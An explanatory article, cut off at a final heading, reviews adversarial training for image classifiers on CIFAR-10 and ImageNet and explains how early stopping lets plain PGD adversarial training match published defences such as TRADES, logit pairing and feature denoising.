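# Early stopping and the proposed improvements to adversarial training: why a simple baseline often matches published defences

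## How adversarial training works and how a defence is scored

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool, and researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly will often mislabel a copy altered too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training produces such copies throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly as well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that became the usual baseline. Other groups then proposed modifications and reported higher scores. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the 2017 method matched nearly all of those modifications once they kept the network from an earlier point in training instead of the end.

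### Adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 and the networks

An adversarial example is an image x plus a small perturbation δ, where the classifier labels x correctly but x + δ incorrectly. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, make explicit that x must be labelled correctly, since an image the classifier already mislabels does not need to be attacked.

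The threat model is the set of input changes that the attacker may make, and it defines what counts as "small". The common one for small images limits the change to any single colour value to ε = 8/255 (an ℓ∞ limit). Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. The attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights, and succeeds with any wrong label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that the field chose such limits so that the true label should never change within them. It also calls this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker could also rotate the image or shift its colours.

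Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These images are tiny by current standards, which matters because adversarial training takes a lot of computation.

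Papers on adversarial training often use two kinds of network, ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet. Both are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input, which makes deep networks easier to train. ResNet-18 is the smaller, with 18 layers, and many papers use a "pre-activation" variant that reorders the operations inside each block. Wide ResNets have many more filters in each layer. Their names give depth and width, so WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers at ten times the base width. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, of which 74 used a Wide ResNet in whole or in part and 13 used a ResNet-18. Rice and colleagues found that, with the training method unchanged, a Wide ResNet scored about 3.5 points higher in robust accuracy than a pre-activation ResNet-18, so comparing a new method on a large network with an old method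 on a small one is a poor test of the methods.

### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula, which for a training set of n images comes to:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

In this formula, xᵢ is the i-th training image, yᵢ is its correct label, and δᵢ is a perturbation from 𝒮, the set that the threat model permits. The loss L grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label, and θ stands for all the network's weights. The inner maximum is the largest loss that a permitted perturbation can cause on one image while the weights are held fixed. The sum, divided by n, averages this worst-case loss over all the training images. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, so the goal of training is to make this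 average as small as possible. Setting every δᵢ to zero removes the inner maximum and leaves ordinary training.

The formula was attractive because it was not tied to a particular attack. If the worst-case loss for an image is small, no permitted change fools the network on that image, whatever procedure an attacker uses. This guarantee requires the true inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD).

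For a single image x with label y, PGD starts from a random permitted perturbation and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\right)$$

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. For each colour value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each value moves up or down by exactly α, or stays the same in the rare case that its gradient is zero. Clipping then cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit.

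If a colour value is 120, ε is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255, the value can range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start adds 5, making it 125. If the gradient there is positive, the first step raises the value to 127. The computer then runs the altered image through the network to get a new gradient. If that is also positive, the second step would raise the value to 129, so clipping brings it back to 128. If it is negative, the value returns to 125. The other 3,071 values change at the same time, each according to the sign of its own gradient. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the result must remain a valid image, so a value of 252 can rise by only 3.

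PGD-10 takes ten steps and can move a value 20 levels in total, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of the same size. To see how well PGD solved the inner problem, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and the team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated perturbations with higher losses.

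Plain adversarial training (PGD-AT) alternates between the two halves of the formula. For each small batch of training images, PGD attacks the current network, and the training program then makes one ordinary weight update on the attacked images. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With PGD-10, each batch takes ten forward and backward passes through the network for the attack and one more for the weight update, which is roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

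Updating the weights on attacked images does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, since a different perturbation could become the worst one. Danskin's theorem shows that, at the true inner maximum, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights also gives a direction that reduces the maximum itself. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and networks trained with PGD have neither. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

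### Epochs, checkpoints and data splits

An epoch is one pass through all the training images. In their CIFAR-10 runs, Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images, or about 390 weight updates per epoch. The learning rate sets how large each update is. They started it at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150, a practice called learning-rate decay. Large updates make fast progress early in training, and smaller ones later let the weights settle. The loss usually drops sharply just after a cut.

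A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, typically from the end of an epoch. A run of 200 epochs can leave 200 checkpoints, and researchers have to choose which one to report. The standard procedure divides the labelled images into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing among checkpoints and settings, and a test set for scoring the chosen network. CIFAR-10 comes without a validation set, so researchers who follow this procedure have to hold out some of the training images. It is easy to skip that step and pick the checkpoint with the best test score.

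Choosing a checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set into the result. Suppose 200 checkpoints would each classify exactly 50% of attacked images correctly given unlimited test images. On 10,000 images, their measured scores would scatter around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point. If the 200 scores were independent, the highest would be near 51.4%, and reporting it would overstate accuracy by 1.4 points. Real checkpoints are tested on the same images and have similar weights, so their chance errors are largely shared. This makes the overstatement smaller, but the highest score still tends to be too high. Choosing on a separate validation set avoids the problem, because a checkpoint that was lucky on the validation images has no reason to be lucky again on the test images.

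Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a pre-activation ResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint classified 53.1% of test images correctly under PGD-10, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set therefore raised the score by only 0.2 points, but some claimed improvements in this literature are not much bigger.

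### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it covers every allowed perturbation of an image. Croce and colleagues note that the computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method stays feasible as the problem grows. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that the network is robust there, since a better attack might have succeeded. The measured score is therefore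 an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and running further attacks on the remaining images can lower it but not raise it.

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network in three ways and attacked each version with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes one step of the full size ε.

| Images used in training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
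|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM-attacked | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-attacked | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The second network looks almost perfectly robust if it is tested only with FGSM. It had fitted the narrow set of changes that a one-step attack produces, and PGD fooled it on every image. The PGD-trained network loses much less accuracy under PGD, but its score still varies by more than ten points depending on the attack. RobustBench lists a network from the same work at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. A robust accuracy is therefore almost meaningless unless the attack is named. The table also shows that the defence lowers clean accuracy by about eight points.

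Running more steps does not always make a weak attack stronger. Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD with a fixed step size often ends up alternating between the same two perturbations at the edge of the permitted range. Once it returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same moves indefinitely, so further steps add nothing. On other images the attack does succeed, but only after thousands of steps. PGD can therefore overestimate robustness by different amounts for different networks, and two defences with equal PGD scores may not be equally robust.

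Certified methods give a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. They prove, image by image, that no permitted change can alter the label, and the share of images with such a proof is the bound. For one small network on RobustBench, the lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound, measured with AutoAttack, is 32.64%, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For most networks, the lower bound is far below the accuracy measured under attack, which is why Croce and colleagues rank defences by upper bounds alone.

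Scores are also subject to sampling error. One percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 100 test images, and shortcuts in testing can shift a score by a large fraction of a point. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which used a quarter of the test images to save computation, reports accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's for the same networks.

### What ordinary training leads one to expect

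According to classical statistics, a model's error on new data first falls during training, then rises as the model starts to learn the noise in its training data. The standard remedy is to stop training before the error rises. Researchers were already studying this method, called early stopping, in neural networks by 1990.

Deep networks mostly did not behave this way. As Rice and colleagues recount, a large network can reach zero error on its training images, in effect memorising them, and still do well on new images. Test performance typically keeps improving after that point, and a larger network tends to do better still. The working rule became to use a big network and train it for as long as practical. Many people do save the best checkpoint, which is technically early stopping, but in ordinary training the test loss falls slowly and the best checkpoint is usually one of the last. People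 who came to adversarial training with that experience had little reason to ask which epoch a published score came from, or to expect robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy keeps rising.

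## The improvements claimed over plain adversarial training, 2018 to 2019

By 2018 PGD-AT was the defence to improve on, largely because it had withstood attack when others had not. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) report in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that Athalye and colleagues, who had just broken several other defences, called it the only one of its kind that they could not break. Most of the proposals that followed still trained on attacked images but added something to the method. Rice and colleagues later cited four that they said early stopping could match: TRADES, logit pairing, feature denoising and ME-Net. A fifth proposal, MART, appeared in 2020 and built on TRADES.

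### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it already mislabels the clean image, or it labels the clean image correctly but some permitted perturbation pushes it over the boundary between two classes. Robust error is therefore a sum:

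$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Here the natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies, and the boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can move across a decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a natural error of 12.7% and a measured boundary error of about 41.5% under 20-step PGD, so most of its failures under attack were on images that it classified correctly when clean.

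Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between consecutive intervals of width ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but an attacker who can shift any input by ε fools it every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so its robust error is half that of the first classifier.

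Neither error can be used directly as a training loss, because a count of mistakes gives no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for problems with two classes, a sum of two smooth losses, one for each error, bounds how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that the bound cannot be improved in general, because it is almost exactly met for some data distributions. Those results don't cover ten classes or predict how a network trained on CIFAR-10 will score. Zhang and colleagues call the multi-class version a heuristic.

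In its usual form, that version trains the network to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

where p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x. The loss L now applies to the clean image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the probabilities for the attacked image depart from those for the clean one, and it is zero when they agree. The paper writes the penalty more generally, with cross-entropy as its example and a weight of 1/λ. For the attacker this makes no difference: with the clean prediction fixed, cross-entropy and KL differ by a constant, so the same perturbation maximises both. In their released code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the weight β and suggest values from 1 to 10.

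A two-class example shows how TRADES differs from PGD-AT. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph of a cat an 80% probability of being a cat, and an attack lowers this to 40%. PGD-AT uses only the attacked image, so its loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The TRADES loss is 0.22 for the clean image plus a KL of 0.335 multiplied by a β of 6, or 2.01, for a total of 2.23. Suppose a second network gives the cat 40% with or without the attack. Its loss is 0.92 under both methods, because the KL is zero. PGD-AT therefore gives the two networks the same loss, while TRADES gives a much lower loss to the one whose prediction doesn't change under attack.

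The attack during training also changes, and now searches for the perturbation that shifts the prediction most. It never uses the correct label, so other groups could later add unlabelled images to the training data. The attack can't start from the clean image, where the KL is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the algorithm first adds a very small amount of random noise.

Increasing β lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, as the theory suggests. On a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.0% clean accuracy and 44.7% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at β = 1, compared with 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5.

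### The 56.6% result and the figure beside it

TRADES became the method to beat because of its CIFAR-10 result with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. With β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. They compared these with 87.30% and 47.04% for PGD-AT. Under the split above, TRADES had 2.4 points more natural error but about 12 points less boundary error, which raised robust accuracy by 9.6 points. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%.

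The 47.04% was a published figure that matches an entry in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' (2017) *cifar10 challenge*, a contest page on which they released a PGD-trained wide network and listed its accuracy under various attacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared their new network with one that another group had trained in 2017 using different code. They also used a slightly smaller perturbation limit of 0.031, or 7.9 colour levels, while the challenge allowed 8.

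They had a check on this, because they had also trained their own WideResNet-34-10 with PGD-AT for a separate set of experiments, and it scored 47.66% under the same 20-step attack. A reader in 2019 could reasonably conclude that PGD-AT reached about 47% accuracy under this attack on a network of this size, whoever ran it.

TRADES also had support from outside the paper's own tests. An entry based on it won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, out of nearly 2,000 submissions. The five best entries from the attack track served as the attackers, so defenders could not choose a weak attack to be tested against. On average, fooling the winning entry took a perturbation 11.4% larger in Euclidean length (ℓ₂) than fooling the runner-up. But the contest used a different dataset and threat model, and it ranked whole entries, so its results don't show how much of the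 lead came from the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the loss made almost no difference. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for PGD-AT. The evidence for a large gain from the loss itself came mainly from CIFAR-10.

### Logit pairing and its refutations

A year earlier, Kannan and colleagues had proposed a similar but simpler penalty, called adversarial logit pairing. Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. The penalty, added to the training loss, is the squared difference between the logits for a clean image and those for its attacked copy. They reasoned that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to put both images in the same class, but not that the attacked copy is closer to its original than to any other image in that class.

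"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported its main results on ImageNet, over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using a network called Inception-v3 and a limit of 16/255. The attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label. This is harder than producing any wrong label, so it gives higher accuracies, but the paper preferred it because ImageNet has many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog. Logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy. The abstract compares this with an earlier defence's 1.5%, but the closer comparison is with the 3.9% from the paper's own version of PGD adversarial training. That version mixed clean and attacked images in every batch, so it was not quite PGD-AT. Accuracy rose much less on smaller datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

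In a side experiment, they trained without attacked images and instead paired the logits of random clean images, usually from different classes. To their surprise, this gave high robustness on MNIST and SVHN. In hindsight, the result looks like a warning, because it is not obvious why a network that never trained on attacks would resist them. A worrying possible explanation is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack, so the network looks more robust than it is.

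Within a few months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Their paper, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, disputed the claimed robustness. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach and colleagues (2018) then reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Rice and colleagues cite this paper for logit pairing, although it is a critique of the method. At least one of the advances that early stopping was said to match had therefore lost much of its credibility before 2020.

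### Feature denoising

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) changed the network but not the loss. They looked at feature maps, the grids of numbers inside a network that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. The maps for a clean image were active mostly around the object, but those for an attacked copy were active across the whole image, including irrelevant regions, even though the pixels had barely changed.

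Their remedy was to insert four denoising blocks into a ResNet. In the best-performing version, each block replaces the features hᵢ at location i with a weighted average over all locations in the map:

$$\tilde{h}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, h_j$$

The weights w_ij sum to one and are largest for locations whose features resemble those at i, so isolated noise tends to average out while repeated structure remains. A learned layer then rescales the result, and the block adds it to its input to preserve useful information that the averaging may have removed. Adversarial training updates the blocks together with the rest of the network.

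On ImageNet, with the same limit as Kannan and colleagues and ten-step targeted PGD, a ResNet-152 with these blocks scored 55.7%. The abstract compares this with 27.9% for logit pairing. But Xie and colleagues also trained a ResNet-152 in the same way without the blocks, and it scored 52.5%. The blocks account for only 3.2 points of the 27.8-point difference. The rest came from a different network and a much better implementation of ordinary adversarial training, with 30 attack steps per update on 128 graphics processors. Even their smaller plain baseline, a ResNet-101, scored 49.7%, which suggests that the 3.9% Kannan and colleagues reported for plain adversarial training was due more to how they trained than to the limits of the method.

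A gain of 3.2 points is still much larger than the sampling error on 50,000 test images, and slightly larger than the 2.8 points gained by moving to the deeper ResNet. The method also won the defence track of a 2018 competition, correctly classifying 50.6% of images against all 48 attackers, about ten points ahead of the runner-up.

### ME-Net and MART

In *ME-Net*, Yang and colleagues (2019) altered the image before it reached the classifier. ME-Net deletes a random share of the pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, a family of methods that recover missing entries in a table by assuming that a few shared patterns explain most of it. Yang and colleagues hoped this would destroy the precise arrangement of small changes that an adversarial perturbation depends on, while preserving the broad structure of the picture. They claimed better robustness than the best published results on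 several datasets, along with better accuracy on clean images.

Defences that process the image before classifying it are hard to evaluate, because PGD needs a gradient back to the original pixels. Xie and colleagues had already noted that attackers could get around some earlier defences of this sort by approximating the missing gradient. A high score for such a method is therefore convincing only if the attack approximated the gradient well.

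Misclassification-aware training, or MART, came from Wang and colleagues in 2020. They had observed that robustness improved when training put more weight on images that the network already got wrong. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) writes out their loss for one image, with the weight of 6 from the original paper:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) + 6\,\big(1 - p_\theta^{(y)}(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

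BCE is a "boosted" cross-entropy, which also penalises the most probable wrong class, and p_θ^(y)(x) is the probability that the network gives the correct label on the clean image. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out that the KL penalty comes from TRADES. MART scales this penalty for each image. Its weight is 0.6 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 4.8 if that probability is 20%, whereas TRADES would use the same β for both. MART is something of a hybrid of TRADES and PGD-AT, because it also applies its main loss to the attacked image, as PGD-AT does.

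### How the papers chose their baselines

The three headline gains with a clear numerical baseline look quite different when set side by side.

| Method | Data and network | Attack | Baseline | Baseline score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD, 20 steps | Mądry and colleagues' released network | 47.04% | 56.61% |
| Logit pairing | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | Worst of several targeted attacks, up to 10 steps | Own mixed-batch PGD training | 3.9% | 27.9% |
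| Feature denoising | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Targeted PGD, 10 steps | Own PGD training, same network without the blocks | 52.5% | 55.7% |

The method compared against the strongest baseline had the smallest gain. Three cases are weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if poor baselines accounted for part of each gain. Borrowing a number from another paper also risks losing details of the experiment. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists logit pairing on ImageNet with a ResNet-101 and an ℓ₂ limit of 12/255, whereas the main experiment used Inception-v3 and a limit of 16/255 on each colour value.

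Length of training received less attention than any of this. Xie and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, with and without their blocks. Kannan and colleagues reported that training took about six days to converge. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they trained TRADES for 100 epochs, but Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the released code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76.

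Pang and colleagues list 200 epochs for the 2017 method, PGD-AT, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. A PGD-AT network on that schedule therefore trained for 100 epochs after its first cut, while a TRADES network from the released code trained for one. Of the 21 papers whose settings Pang and colleagues tabulated, only TRADES and Rice and colleagues' study ended training early in this way. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, it lost most of its advantage.

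## Early stopping matches the newer methods, February 2020

Rice and colleagues posted their paper on 26 February 2020, together with their code and training logs. They repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment rather than proposing a new defence, and measured robust accuracy on the test images after every epoch. They found that PGD-AT produced its most robust network about halfway through training.

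### The learning curve on CIFAR-10

The main run used a Wide ResNet with width factor 10 and the usual 200-epoch schedule. Shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under PGD-10. Its robust accuracy then declined, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, and anyone tracking only that or the training loss would have missed the decline.

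The logs in Rice, Wong and Kolter's *robust overfitting* (2020), the code release that accompanies the paper, show the decline epoch by epoch. One log covers a shorter run of a pre-activation ResNet-18, which lasted 110 epochs with a single learning-rate cut after 60. All robust accuracies in this log are under PGD-10.

| Epochs completed | Learning rate | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
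|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 46.0% | 47.2% | 73.4% |
| 61 | 0.01 | 52.3% | 51.7% | 79.8% |
| 65 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 52.6% | 81.1% |
| 80 | 0.01 | 60.1% | 50.7% | 82.0% |
| 110 | 0.01 | 63.9% | 48.1% | 83.3% |

Before the cut, the network's robust accuracy is about the same on training and test images. The cut raises both scores by several points within one epoch. After epoch 65, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images, where the network eventually loses 4.5 of the 5.4 points it gained from the cut. The loss on attacked test images drops from 1.41 to 1.25 after the cut but ends at 1.50, which is worse than before the cut.

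The network is also far from memorising its training set when the decline begins. At its best epoch, it correctly classifies only 56% of the training images under the attack.

### Other datasets and the ImageNet checkpoints

Rice and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on three more datasets: SVHN, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has images like those of CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They also tried a second threat model, which limits the Euclidean (ℓ₂) length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each colour value. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy on the test images at any epoch, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

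| Dataset | Limit | Best | Final | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
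| ImageNet | ℓ₂, probably 3 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

Robust accuracy fell in every row, but by very different amounts. On SVHN the decline began before the first learning-rate cut, and under the ℓ₂ limit it began after only nine epochs. Those runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. Rice and colleagues suggest that this rate was already low enough for overfitting to begin, which would mean the cut matters only because it lowers the rate.

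The ImageNet rows show the largest falls but need the most careful interpretation. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so instead of starting from scratch, Rice and colleagues continued training two ResNet-50 networks that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues had released in *Robustness (Python Library)* (2019). The ℓ₂ network had already trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least ten at 0.01. The ℓ∞ network had no surviving logs, so its original training length is unknown. Further training first improved the ℓ∞ network from 33.6% to 37.3%, then made it much worse.

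Clean accuracy also fell in these two runs, by 13.5 points under the ℓ∞ limit and 23.1 under the ℓ₂ limit, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had risen slightly. Robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ run was also very unstable, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. The two runs are good evidence that long training at a low learning rate can badly damage a robust ImageNet network, but weaker evidence that the damage is the same phenomenon as on CIFAR-10, or that it is really three or four times as large.

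The paper also gives inconsistent values for the ImageNet ℓ₂ limit, and Rice and colleagues did not correct them in the final version, published at ICML in July 2020. The results table gives 76/255, the text gives 128/255 (about 0.5), and the preprint's appendix describes an attack within a radius of 3. A radius of 3 is almost certainly right. Engstrom and colleagues report 35.2% robust accuracy for their released network at a radius of 3 and 54.4% at a radius of 0.5, and only the first figure is compatible with a best score of 37.0% after further training. The name of the folder that holds the run also includes "eps_3".

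Robust overfitting also occurred when Rice and colleagues trained a network on one-step FGSM attacks instead of PGD. The step was small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, but robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. A run of only 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, ended at 46.8%. A short schedule can therefore have the same effect as early stopping, without the need to choose a checkpoint. But the schedule has to be the right length, because too few epochs left the network undertrained and too many brought the overfitting back.

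### The comparison with TRADES

Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% accuracy for TRADES under 20-step PGD, against a published 47.0% for PGD-AT. To test whether the TRADES loss was responsible for this gap, Rice and colleagues used the same attack on the best checkpoint from their own PGD-AT run. The checkpoint scored 57.7%, about a point above the published TRADES result.

They then ran the public TRADES code on the same 200-epoch schedule as PGD-AT, changing nothing else. The best TRADES checkpoint reached 55.9% robust accuracy, a little below the published figure, but accuracy had fallen to 49.4% by the end of training. TRADES also showed robust overfitting, and its published score depended on stopping before most of the drop.

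The two methods can also be compared under Rice and colleagues' PGD-10 attack, which was about a point stronger than Zhang and colleagues' 20-step attack.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training | Clean accuracy at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 84.1% |

Stopping at the best checkpoint instead of the end of training improves PGD-AT by 8.2 points and TRADES by 5.6. The two methods differ by less than two points at either stage, with PGD-AT ahead at the best checkpoint and TRADES ahead at the end. Comparing a late PGD-AT checkpoint with an early TRADES checkpoint puts TRADES 6.4 points ahead, even if its loss offers no real advantage. The published baseline of 47.0% is close to PGD-AT's final score here, so most of the original 9.6-point gap probably came from such a comparison.

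The paper gives the same final figure for TRADES, 49.4%, next to the best scores from both attacks, although those scores differ by about a point. The score therefore fell by 5.6 or 6.5 points, depending on which attack produced the final figure. The paper also says that both methods used a Wide ResNet of depth 28, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported depth 34. The Wide ResNet option in the released SVHN script has depth 34 too, so "28" may be an error. If it is correct, PGD-AT matched TRADES with a shallower network, which would hardly weaken the result.

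More importantly, Rice and colleagues left the other TRADES settings unchanged, so the two runs may have differed in more than the loss. Later work found that even small changes in weight decay can affect such comparisons. The paper also doesn't report variation across repeated runs, since its standard deviations describe the last five epochs of a single run. PGD-AT's lead of one or two points is too small to show that it is the better method, but TRADES clearly did not have an advantage of nearly ten points.

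Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train two networks, each on two learning-rate schedules. Three of the four combinations clearly overfitted. The exception was the smaller network, ResNet-18, on Zhang and colleagues' schedule, which cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and ends at epoch 100. On that schedule, the Wide ResNet did best in the epoch right after the first cut, which is where the released TRADES code stops.

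Rice and colleagues also trained TRADES under an ℓ₂ limit, where its best checkpoint reached only 46.4%, compared with 71.6% for PGD-AT. Zhang and colleagues had not published settings for this case, so Rice and colleagues used the attack settings that had worked for PGD-AT. The 25-point gap seems more likely to come from badly chosen settings than from a weakness of the loss.

### Was the gain an effect of choosing on the test set?

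Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint behind the 57.7% by its score on the test images, which tends to overstate accuracy. They acknowledged this problem and said the published TRADES score also depended on a choice made using the test set.

Chance alone cannot explain the main effect. The decline on CIFAR-10 is 8.2 points, many times the sampling error, and it continues over many epochs. The objection is stronger for small differences, such as the 1.1 points between early-stopped PGD-AT and the published TRADES figure.

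To check this, Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 1,000 images held out. After each epoch, they attacked the held-out images and saved the network if it beat its previous best score on them. The checkpoint chosen this way scored 0.2 points lower on the test set than the best checkpoint.

A held-out set of 1,000 images is enough to choose a checkpoint because the choice doesn't require a precise ranking. A score near 53% on that many images has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is far too coarse to rank checkpoints that differ by a few tenths. But in the log above, the first 12 epochs after the learning-rate cut all have test scores between 51.6% and 52.6%, so choosing any of them loses at most a point. The held-out scores only need to be precise enough to separate this group from the much worse checkpoints before the cut and near the end. Every checkpoint is also scored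 on the same images, so part of the noise is shared and cancels in comparisons.

The check shows that one can get nearly all the benefit of early stopping without looking at the test set. It covers one small network on one dataset, and Rice and colleagues did not repeat it for the Wide ResNet or TRADES. If the bias were as small there, PGD-AT would still match the published TRADES score. But the 0.2 points come from a single run, so they can't be subtracted from other results as a correction.

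Validation also adds little time. In the logged run, an epoch took about 277 seconds to train, and testing on all 10,000 test images under PGD-10 took another 52 seconds. At that rate, attacking 1,000 held-out images would take about five seconds. Rice and colleagues ended the paper by urging others to use validation sets and look at their learning curves.

### Learning-rate schedules

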